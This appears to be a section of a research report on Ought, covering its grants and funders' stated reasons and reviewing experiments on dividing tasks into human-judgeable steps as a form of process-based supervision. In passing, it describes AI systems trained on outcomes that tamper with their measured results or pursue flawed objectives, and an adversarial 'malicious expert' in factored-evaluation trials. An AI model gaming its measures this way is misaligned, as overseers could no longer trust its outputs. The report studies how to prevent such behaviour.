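Ought also described a benefit that doesn't depend on AI systems becoming dangerous. Training on results requires data that, for some important work, arrives too late or never. A developer can check a short-term prediction within half an hour, but a thirty-year forecast can't be scored until the thirty years have passed. Policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research have the same problem. Meanwhile, developers can easily collect data on whether a video kept someone watching or a short conversation changed their mind.

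Ought called this the argument from differential capabilities, because it depends on which abilities improve faster than others. Christiano had made much the same point in 2019, using a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick experiment gives the answer. Machine learning widens this gap by searching through far more strategies than people could try. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* notes that the worry assumes the gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, which already favour what they can measure.

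Decomposition might narrow the gap by replacing results that nobody has yet with judgements that people can make today. Ought's example is a system that advises businesses on product launches and hiring. An outcome-based version learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, as measured by returns or another long-term metric. A process-based version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who uses AI tools to examine each one thoroughly. The process-based version can start learning before any returns come in.

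A funder who doubts that AI will ever seize power could still value process-based supervision. In his forum comment, Stuhlmüller quotes Ajeya Cotra's argument that people should make each generation of AI as helpful as possible in fuzzy domains, so that they enter the next stage with the best available assistants for forecasting, policy and research. Ought expected this benefit to merge eventually with the safety benefit. If developers know only how to build outcome-based systems, either they can't use AI for most of the tasks they care about, or they use highly effective systems that pursue flawed objectives.

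Step supervision is attractive when there are no results to judge by, but the lack of results also makes the method hard to test. If no one can score a thirty-year forecast, researchers can't directly show that a careful process produces better ones. They can test the process on one-year forecasts and argue that it carries over, but the slow causes that dominate over thirty years may barely show in the first year.

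Another difficulty is that better reasoning helps everyone, not only safety researchers. A commenter on Ought's strategy post asked whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Ought replied that a tool useful enough to greatly affect capabilities should also be very useful for safety, and that it would concentrate on supporting safety researchers, though it admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". The benefits and harms would therefore probably grow together, and which would be larger depends on who uses the tool and for what. The commenter also doubted that better planning would make powerful actors more careful, since few of them seem to care enough even about risks that people can predict fairly well, such as pandemics.

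### A simple funding model

A funder can put the main argument into numbers by asking how likely a grant is to prevent serious harm. Four things would have to be true:

- **H:** without a change of method, outcome-based training would cause serious harm.
- **W:** decomposition can work well enough to prevent that harm.
- **A:** developers would adopt a working version if they had one.
- **T:** the grant makes the method ready in time, when it otherwise would have been late.

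The chance that all four hold is:

P(H) × P(W given H) × P(A given H and W) × P(T given H, W and A)

Nobody has measured these four quantities, but with illustrative values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, their product is 0.0009, or about one chance in 1,100.

Each value is conditional on the ones before it, which can change the answer considerably. Suppose a funder thinks decomposition has a 0.2 chance of working across all possible futures. Outcome training may cause serious harm mostly in futures where end-to-end systems far outperform decomposed ones, and there the chance might be only 0.1. Using 0.2 would then double the estimate. Similarly, if companies would adopt decomposition eagerly because it makes better products, A goes up, but T probably goes down, because those companies might have paid for the research themselves.

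Because the model multiplies, halving any one factor halves the result, and doubling any one doubles it.

| Change to the illustrative values | Calculation | Chance that the grant prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Decomposition is half as likely to work | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.00045 |
| Developers are twice as likely to adopt it | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.0018 |
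| Both of these changes | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Every factor is halved | 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.025 | about 0.00006 |
| Every factor is doubled | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.0144 |

Two people could easily differ by a factor of four on each question, and their results would then differ by a factor of 256. The last factor, T, leaves the most room for disagreement. It could plausibly be 0.005 or 0.2, depending on who else is working on the problem, whereas raising the chance of harm from 0.3 to its maximum of 1 would slightly more than triple the result.

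The blog post *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) suggests a way to estimate T. If a plan would prevent AI from destroying the world, the gain from completing it *n* years earlier is roughly *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly probability of disaster around the time the plan would be completed. If the 0.3 chance of harm is spread evenly over thirty years, *f* is 0.01. A grant that brings decomposition forward by eighteen months then covers 0.015 of the probability, which is one twentieth of 0.3 and gives the illustrative T of 0.05. If the same risk is concentrated in ten years and the method would arrive during them, six months is enough for the same T. If the method would arrive long before or long after the danger, the grant makes almost no difference.

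The result is also of little use until the funder compares it with other uses of the money. If the alternative is another grant aimed at the same harm, H cancels out, and the choice depends on which method is more likely to work, be adopted and need the funding. The model leaves out the value of better forecasts and policy advice, which would favour the grant. It also leaves out any harm from speeding up AI capabilities. With the illustrative values, a grant that raised the overall chance of the same catastrophe by even one in a thousand would do more harm than good.

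## What did funders pay for, and what reasons did they give?

Between May 2018 and mid-2023, funders awarded or recommended nine grants to Ought, worth about $9.2 million in total. Most funders explained their decisions in a sentence or two. Funders mentioned process-based supervision in their published reasons only for the last two grants, in 2022 and 2023.

Open Philanthropy made three of the nine grants, all to Ought. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* records the first, $525,000 when Ought was a new organisation. The second, in November 2019, was $1 million. For the third, in January 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives $1,593,333, but Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives $1,333,333. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, so another donor may have covered the remaining $260,000, though neither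 organisation says so.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a committee that distributes donations made through Effective Altruism Funds, gave Ought an unrestricted $50,000 in April 2019. It had already given $10,000 in October 2018, according to Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications*. In each round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a panel advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. The fund lists three recommendations for Ought.

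By far the largest award, $5 million, came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund set up with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) announced it in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. The last of the nine was a recommendation of $358,000. It appears in both the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list and *Ought, Inc* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

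| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | "Deliberation and amplification" is important and neglected; trust in Christiano; a flexible plan; signs of a well-run group |
| October 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 | An interesting approach worth trying, with a strong team |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Largely the same, plus a wish to widen Ought's funding base |
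| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | The research is relevant to AI alignment |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | "General support" |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | Factored cognition is relevant to AI alignment; a committee set the sum |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $542,000 | "General support" |
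| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $5,000,000 | Building Elicit, as a contribution to supervising AI through process-based systems |
| First half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute or Jaan Tallinn | $358,000 | Building Elicit, and research arguing for supervision of process as well as outcomes |

The total leaves out a separate grant Christiano made in 2018, because Open Philanthropy mentioned it without giving the amount. The EA Forum wiki page *Ought* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's contribution at nearly $800,000 by mid-2022, but the fund's own list adds up to only $642,000 by then.

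### Open Philanthropy's case

In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected its money, together with Christiano's, to pay for up to three new staff and to support the work for one to three years. It gave four reasons:

- It considered research on deliberation and amplification, as an approach to AI safety, both important and neglected.
- Christiano was excited by Ought's plan and work, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement.
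- The plan looked flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and change course.
- There were minor signs that Ought was well run. They included an affiliation with the Stanford researcher Noah Goodman, a place in a start-up accelerator, and the research, prototypes and talks that Stuhlmüller had already produced.

Only the first reason concerns the value of the research, while the others are reasons to back these people. It is normal to give reasons of that kind when a group has almost no results to assess. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers from the grant and said it would treat any as a bonus.

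The first reason comes closest to the later argument. Ought planned to build prototypes for "decomposing and automating deliberation", and to organise people and algorithms so that the combined system would stay aligned as the algorithms did more of the work. Stuhlmüller also believed that people would eventually use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions, which anticipates Ought's later point about tasks with no usable results. But Open Philanthropy did not contrast judging a system's steps with scoring its results, or mention the danger that a system trained on results might tamper with them.

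Open Philanthropy planned to check in with Ought every year about its hiring, research, software and testing, and to ask whether other researchers were building on its work. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had investigated the grant, expected to lean strongly towards renewing it if Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers found the research progress impressive. He expected other measures of success to matter less.

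Open Philanthropy renewed its funding after eighteen months but did not report what progress Ought had made. The only reason it published for the $1 million was that Ought did research on "factored condition" (evidently a slip for "factored cognition"), which it considered relevant to AI alignment.

The largest of the three grants came two months later. Open Philanthropy's committee for effective altruism support set the amount by aggregating its members' judgements. This method can produce a precise sum even when members disagree about the reasons, since one may value the research and another the team. On the case for the grant, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups. The 2019 write-up gives hardly any pros or cons, and the 2018 one gives reasons in favour but no comparable account of reservations. As far as the public can tell, about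 $2.6 million of later funding therefore rests on four reasons that Open Philanthropy published for a grant one fifth that size.

### Christiano's several roles

Christiano was the main source of the ideas Ought was testing. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which cited his enthusiasm as a reason for the first grant, and he donated to Ought himself at the same time. He sat on Ought's board too, and still held both positions when Filan interviewed him in December 2021.

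Open Philanthropy disclosed the advisory role and the parallel grant in its 2018 write-up. It did not mention a board seat, though Christiano may not have had one yet in May 2018. It also planned for "another technical advisor" to join Dewey's yearly check-ins, which seems like a modest safeguard against relying on Christiano alone.

I don't think this arrangement was improper. Very few people understood amplification in 2018, and a funder would have had trouble finding anyone better informed than the inventor. His gift also suggests that he meant what he said. But an inventor's belief in his own idea is weak evidence that it works, and Open Philanthropy named no other expert who had assessed the research.

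The Long-Term Future Fund said in *Long term future fund april 2019 grant decisions* (2019) that Ought received almost all its funding from only two sources and was trying to change that. The two were probably Open Philanthropy and Christiano. If so, both sources depended on Christiano's opinion, because Open Philanthropy was relying partly on his judgement.

The same fund managers gave the clearest reservation in any of these write-ups. When they made their first grant, they understood that Ought was limited more by hiring than by money, so they gave only a small amount, partly to show other applicants what sort of organisation they liked to fund. They raised no objection to the research, which they thought was interesting and worth trying.

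Events gave their doubt some support. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was meant to help pay for staff including a web developer, and in July 2019 Christiano publicly appealed for an experienced one to rebuild the software for Ought's experiments. This may have been an additional post, but good candidates were evidently hard to find.

### What Christiano said the money was for

That appeal was part of a longer public case for Ought, dated 25 July 2019 in LessWrong's *Ought* index. Christiano disclosed that he was a donor and board member. He said Ought was probably the best available use of extra money for AI safety, and that it was the main AI safety project he gave to. He also said Ought was spending around $1 million a year. At that rate, the grant Open Philanthropy made that November would have covered about half its costs for two years.

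He argued that training pushes a system towards a measurable objective, so even if nothing else goes wrong, the system behaves like an expert paid to maximise that objective. Developers therefore need an objective that rewards the system for revealing what it knows, even when nobody else understands the work well enough to judge it.

Ought's largest project at the time, factored evaluation, tested whether people could build such an objective out of small judgements. In a typical experiment, an honest expert and a malicious expert each answered a question about a long article, and a judge had to choose between their answers. The judge could read only a few hundred characters of the article but could ask sub-questions, which the experts also answered. Further rounds of the same contest could settle any dispute about a sub-answer. The experiment failed if the malicious expert could still get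 a bad answer accepted. Christiano hoped the method would work well at scale before AI systems were powerful enough to replace the experts.

This differs from the 2022 rationale because factored evaluation divides up the work of *judging* an answer, without limiting how the expert produces it. An AI expert would learn from the verdict on its finished work, and it could be a single opaque network. Under Ought's 2022 definitions, training a network this way would look more like outcome-based supervision with a very careful judge than like a decomposed system. It could count as myopic approval if the judge always ruled before anyone acted on the answer. Both projects need people to be able to divide hard questions, so money for one helped the other, but a donor persuaded by Christiano in 2019 had not yet been asked to believe that training on results was the problem.

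Christiano gave a second reason that did not depend on his views about AI being right. People find it harder to delegate work when they cannot see at once how well it went, as he had illustrated with Bob the voter. He was more confident that this was a real problem than that the current understanding of AI alignment was correct. So a donor could reject his picture of advanced AI and still think the research worthwhile, although Christiano admitted that it would not be his highest priority without the link to AI.

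A reader asked whether economists had already studied how to pay experts whom nobody can check. Christiano replied that economists usually assume the employer eventually sees a result, at least in part or at some cost. He knew of no economic work on the case with no external truth to check against, apart from negative results that authors use to justify assuming that one exists. This is a better argument for calling the research neglected than anything in Open Philanthropy's write-ups, but it rests on one person's knowledge of a large literature. Christiano was also less sure of his claim that economists had not fully solved the easier versions of the problem.

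### When process-based supervision entered the record

Stuhlmüller and Byun published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* on 5 April 2022, more than two years after Open Philanthropy's last grant to Ought. The FTX Future Fund's award followed within weeks. Beckstead and colleagues described it as support for building Elicit, and added that this would help research on making AI safer by extending human supervision through "process-based systems". The Future of Life Institute was more explicit in 2023, saying that Ought argued for supervising the process of machine-learning systems as well as their outcomes, to avoid risks from "goal misspecification and opaque AI systems". Flawed measures of success and computation that people cannot see are the two dangers that Ought's safety case covers.

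The process-supervision rationale is therefore documented for the 2022 and 2023 grants, and only inferred for the earlier ones. The inference has some support, because the same people were working on closely related ideas throughout. But the earlier funders gave other reasons or none, and Ought's main project in 2019 did not require developers to stop training on results.

Even the later texts contain only half of the argument. Neither the Future Fund nor the Future of Life Institute mentioned factored cognition, and Open Philanthropy mentioned it in 2020 without mentioning process-based supervision. Ought connected the two in August 2022, when it wrote that Elicit's architecture was "based on supervising reasoning processes, not outcomes, an implementation of factored cognition". One forum reader, however, was confused about what Ought's work had to do with alignment, because Ought had won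 its early endorsements by testing Christiano's ideas and had since moved on to Elicit.

It is also hard to know how much the rationale influenced the later decisions. The $5 million came through the Future Fund's regranting programme, which gave more than a hundred outside people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to grant. The fund approved their recommendations by default. Its staff screened mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues did not say who recommended Ought or what that person found convincing.

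The staff reported that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. Regrants totaled about $31 million at that point, so the other 20% was about $6 million, enough to include all of Ought's award. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show whether the staff themselves were persuaded.

The 2023 decision followed a more elaborate procedure, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). Six recommenders each stated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then let them take turns allocating funds according to those values. The donors chose how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The procedure is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over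 those that all of them mildly like. Ought's $358,000 could reflect one strong supporter or several lukewarm ones. No recommender publicly opposed any grant in that round.

In both cases, the wording may have come from Ought. The Future of Life Institute's text is a project summary that closely resembles how Ought described itself. The institute was willing to publish this account of the grant, but that is weaker evidence than a funder's own analysis would be.

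### Who paid the last two grants?

Either Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute may have funded the 2023 recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Tallinn as the source, but the Future of Life Institute lists the same sum among its own grants. Tallinn and the institute were both donors in that round, and the announcement did not say which of them funded each grant. A commenter on Austin (2023), *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, noticed this omission and suggested working out the split from the two donors' own lists.

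The institute seems to me more likely to have made the grant. The fund's list names Tallinn as the source of every grant it shows from that round, even though the institute was also a donor, so the fund probably didn't check the label for each grant. For the next round, the same list does name the institute where it and Tallinn shared a grant, and gives each donor's amount. The fund is also more likely to have filled in a column carelessly than the institute is to have claimed a grant it did not make. The conflict is still unresolved, and neither entry proves that the money arrived. The institute calls the sum an "amount recommended", and the fund warned that some grants in the round might not happen if they were difficult to finalise.

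Confirming payment matters more for the FTX award, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six months after the grant. The EA Forum page counted the full $5 million as received by July 2022, but its only source was the Future Fund's list of grants, which shows that the fund approved the award, not when it transferred the money or whether it paid in instalments. It remains unconfirmed whether Ought received the full amount.

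Grants with process-based supervision as a rationale make up about 58% of Ought's recorded funding if FTX paid in full, and about 9% if it paid nothing. The 9% comes entirely from the single recommendation in 2023.

### Karnofsky's essay as a funder's view

Open Philanthropy published no statement giving process-based supervision as a reason for its grants to Ought, but Karnofsky took the idea seriously while he was its co-head. On 29 August 2022 he published *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, part of a series on what people should do if AI powerful enough to transform society arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. The essay surveys strategies for aligning such a system, including process-based supervision, and explains why each might or might not work.

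The essay is good evidence that a senior funder considered the method worth developing, but poor evidence of why Open Philanthropy had funded Ought. It assesses technical strategies rather than grants, and the last grant was 31 months old by then. Karnofsky's version of the method is also myopic approval, so a funder who accepted his argument could reasonably choose not to fund work on decomposition.

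Karnofsky's support was not independent of the earlier endorsements. He wrote that the essay drew heavily on conversations with Christiano, with Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, and with Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk. Its background assumptions followed Cotra's analysis of how AI systems might take over. Christiano therefore helped shape the research plan, the first major grant and that funder's most prominent later statement of interest, so the agreement among them should count for less than three independent judgements.

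## Can difficult work be divided into steps that people can judge?

A decomposed system works only if someone can divide the task well, the parts do their small steps correctly, a judge notices when they don't, and the answers combine into a correct whole. The experiments in this section apply mainly to decomposed systems, which rely on dividing the task more than myopic approval or step-level reward does. The results depend heavily on the task, and most of all on whether people already knew how to divide it.

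### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve problems in relay. Each player spent ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One simple example is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

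The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. That makes relay look worse than it was, because they spent a total of only 48 hours, or about seven turns per problem, and only 25 problems got more than five players. But even the longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, ended with a one-line bug still in the code. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that.

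Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained task. One player recalled a problem about prime numbers where the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which could be done in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it.

Relay differed from the tree of workspaces Stuhlmüller had described, since players worked one after another, saw the original problem and could not delegate. Most players had little practice, and Ought ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber later told a reader that little could be concluded about the larger question, because the difficulty could have come from the problems, the teams or the software. The experiment is still decent evidence that unpractised people don't spontaneously divide a hard problem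 into ten-minute pieces.

### Judging an argument from a few hundred characters

Ought then turned to factored evaluation, the method of judging answers piece by piece that Christiano had described to donors in 2019. In the experiment reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The employee then built a small argument tree, supporting the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to rebut each step.

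Judges who had not read the review then rated one step at a time. They saw at most about 600 characters, while a whole review might run to 5,000. Ought counted a claim as accepted only if the judges thought every step in its tree probably held.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, judging 20 of 51 correctly. With two levels of argument and the best settings, judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. With one level of argument, accuracy was 65%, and Ought could not say whether the second level helped.

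Ought picked the settings, a pass mark and a rule for combining several judges' ratings, after seeing the data. Accuracy fell to 59% and 55% under two other reasonable choices. The rule for combining ratings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

At one intermediate setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had not noticed that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, but the subclaims seemed sufficient because they covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. The rebutter could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is missing.

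In another case, the words "kids" and "brats" made a group of activists sound like high-school students. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues, such as one character being a college graduate, were scattered through the review, and no short extract contained enough of them. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A reviewer may praise a film by describing its heroine's miserable day at length, without ever saying that the film is good.

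Ought hoped that deeper trees would capture more of this context. But deeper trees also have more steps at which judges can wrongly reject a true claim. If every claim rests on three subclaims, a tree with two levels has four steps to judge and a tree with five levels has 121. Even if judges accepted each sound step 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, a true claim would pass all 121 steps only about 30% of the time.

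In its 2022 Q&A, Ought said that its early experimental findings had seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task" and unlikely to hold up in real use. It gave this as a reason for building Elicit, a product whose users would bring tasks that people actually wanted done. Ought also said it sometimes worried that it might "over-apply the decomposition hammer", but it saw learning where decomposition helps as part of the research.

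### Books and papers

Language models did better on tasks that were easy to divide. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used the existing divisions in books to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until it had a single summary of the book. People demonstrated the task and compared the model's attempts, which they could do quickly without having read the whole book. This is close to supervising a decomposed system, although GPT-3 was a large network, not the small, well-understood part that Ought wanted.

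The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. Cutting fiction by length can lose important details. If a detective novel mentions a muddy boot in chapter two, whoever summarises that chapter has no reason to keep it, and nobody higher in the tree can recover it when the boot turns out to matter in chapter thirty. Wu and colleagues used a 2020 model, so the 5% figure is little evidence of what the method could achieve now. They did show that people can supervise work on a text they haven't read, at least when the text comes in natural pieces.

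In *Iterated Decomposition*, Ought used language models to answer questions about research papers. The starting version, which Elicit already used, ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had a language model answer from the top one. A developer compared the answers with correct ones, inspected the intermediate steps to find which one had caused a wrong answer, improved that step or split it further, and repeated the process. Ought measured the results on papers it had held back for testing.

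| Task | Test items | Starting version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

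On the placebo question, the starting version got 14 trials wrong because it had failed to find the passage that said most clearly that the trial used a placebo. All 14 did use one. The final version had two branches. One listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any of them received a placebo, and the other checked every paragraph for a mention of a placebo. Ought examined the records and found that almost all of the improvement came from checking every paragraph.

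A crude rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, compared with 98% for the full decomposition. On describing the placebo, the rule scored only 10% and the decomposition scored 65%, so the decomposition was useful on the harder task, though twenty test items is a very small sample.

The procedure also changed in ways other than finer division. For the question of how well participants kept to their treatment, a better method of choosing paragraphs, which used a larger model, raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding worked examples by experts raised it to 70%. For the language-processing papers, the same two changes raised accuracy from 38% to 55% and then to 69%. Roughly half of each gain therefore came from the expert examples. However, the procedure had been developed on medical trials and still worked best on papers from another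 field, which is some evidence that a division can carry over to new material.

In all these tasks, a human developer chose how to divide the work and could test that choice against known correct answers. Nobody could use the same cycle of checking and repair on a thirty-year forecast, because the correct answer isn't known yet. *Iterated Decomposition* also acknowledges that its decompositions, like almost all earlier ones, were fairly simple, even when they made hundreds of calls to a model.

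Correct sub-answers do not guarantee a correct final answer, either. *Iterated Decomposition* cites 2022 research by Press and colleagues on questions that combine several simpler ones. Even when a model could answer every part of a question correctly, it got the full question wrong around 40% of the time. Prompting the model to ask and answer follow-up questions lowered this error rate, so some of the errors came from skipping the steps.

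### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now let three independent attempts at each step take a majority vote. The step succeeds if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

The chance of getting through all 100 steps becomes 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%, so a process that usually failed now usually succeeds with three times the work. This is the best technical argument for small steps, because separate attempts at a small step can be compared, whereas two long reports rarely match closely enough to count votes.

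The calculation depends on the attempts failing independently, and often they won't. Three copies of a model may all misread the same ambiguous passage. If the copies share half of their mistakes, all three fail on 0.5% of steps, and the chance of finishing falls from 97% to about 60%.

A high average success rate can also include a step that voting makes worse. If 99 steps succeed 99.6% of the time and one succeeds only 40% of the time, because a particular wrong answer looks better than the right one, the average is still 99%. A vote of three makes the easy steps almost certain to succeed, but it lowers the hard step from 40% to 35%, so the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. Adding voters lowers that rate further, because the majority becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer.

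Ought's film-review judges had something like this problem. They tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average rating was above 50% even when the expert knew that the claim was false. Averaging more judges' ratings would have made these errors more consistent without correcting them. Ought's most accurate setting therefore relied on the most sceptical ratings for each step, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. The report later discusses a harder case, in which nobody can locate the error in a flawed argument.

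Voting on steps also cannot fix a bad plan. If the plan for the iron-supplement review does not include checking whether a study's participants were anaemic, that information will still be missing even if all three answers to every other question are perfect.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes the voting calculation close to its limit, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so twenty disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one go could manage five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

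Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and all wrong attempts agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is:

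1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of an error-free run.

| Required lead, *k* | 100 steps, 99% reliable | 1,048,575 steps, 99% reliable | 1,048,575 steps, 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 99% | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% | over 99.99% |

The model erred in about one in a thousand answers of ordinary length, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

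Dividing the task into small steps was essential. An agent that had to produce 1,000 moves at once, at 99% reliability per move, would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting among such agents would almost never select the correct sequence.

Even in this very regular puzzle, separate votes on the same step sometimes shared errors. In the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent, unless the system discarded suspicious answers. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long, on the theory that a long answer about a simple move meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

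The puzzle came with a known decomposition. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, every step had the same form, and a short program could have computed each correct move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, which means carrying out a plan, rather than insight, which means coming up with one. They see the central open question as whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small enough steps, or that would take too much computation to divide.

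Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which agents divided the problem themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split it in two, others voted on the proposals, and they repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. Meyerson and colleagues call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, but long multiplication is another task that people have known how to divide into steps for centuries.

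The experiment involved no training, so it is not an example of process-based supervision. It supports the claim that a decomposed system can work once someone has found the right way to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that small steps would make AI systems easier to audit and isolate, and would let developers rely on smaller models. They did not test this argument, which closely resembles Ought's argument about safety.

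### Why companies find this hard

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published what he called an intentionally one-sided attack on problem factorisation, his term for the same idea. He thought there was already plenty of evidence on the question. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, he argued, but anyone who has worked at one with more than a dozen people knows that they are bad at it. In his view, well-meaning staff don't solve this, because coordination and clean interfaces between pieces of work are scarce however hard people try.

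One of Wentworth's examples is writing a contract. A business owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and a lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two could together. People have had centuries and plenty of money to close that gap, but they still have no general method.

An engineer who shared his doubts described teams of ten that designed complicated devices. The best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, so the members had to constantly explain things to one another until their understandings largely overlapped. He thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

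Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive markets divide work very well. But he objected that a general method for aligning AI has to divide nearly every problem, including the sub-problems that arise, and that a single one that is hard to divide can make the whole effort fail. He also complained that the encouraging papers had chosen tasks that were easy to divide and had written the division in by hand. This fairly describes the results on research papers and the million-step result that came three years later.

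His use of the relay experiment is weaker. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually somebody would ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. The published write-up also reports that relay was inefficient, but it describes problems on which players quickly built on one another's work to reach the right answer.

Several replies point to differences between a company and a tree of AI models:

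- Employees have careers and rivalries, whereas copies of one model could all have the same aim. Economists explain much of the waste in organisations by conflicting interests, so removing the conflict might remove the waste.
- A company has to teach its way of working to every new employee. A developer can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy of the model can then follow it.
- A tree of models could be vastly larger than any company, and might be able to use strategies that no company can.

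Wentworth accepted the second of these, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should be testing such procedures on people. The appeal to size did not persuade him, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. As for shared aims, he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought that a large tree would tend to pass upward the messages that sounded most urgent or convincing, true or not, even if everyone in it was honest.

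Before anyone played the relay game, one person who replied had predicted that ten-minute turns would be too short. For one hard puzzle about cube numbers, they expected a relay to take more than fifty times as long as one person working alone. They said they would have been much more hopeful about thirty-minute turns. So a believer in factored cognition could expect the relay experiment to fail, which limits how much its failure should change anyone's mind.

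The replies seem strong on coordination but explain much less about where the divisions come from. Even with a thousand loyal, identical assistants, somebody still has to notice that the laser problem is really an algorithm problem. Longer turns would help, since a person can learn the surrounding problem in a day but not in ten minutes. But longer turns also allow more of the unseen thinking that decomposed systems are supposed to limit, though it would be acceptable under myopic approval.

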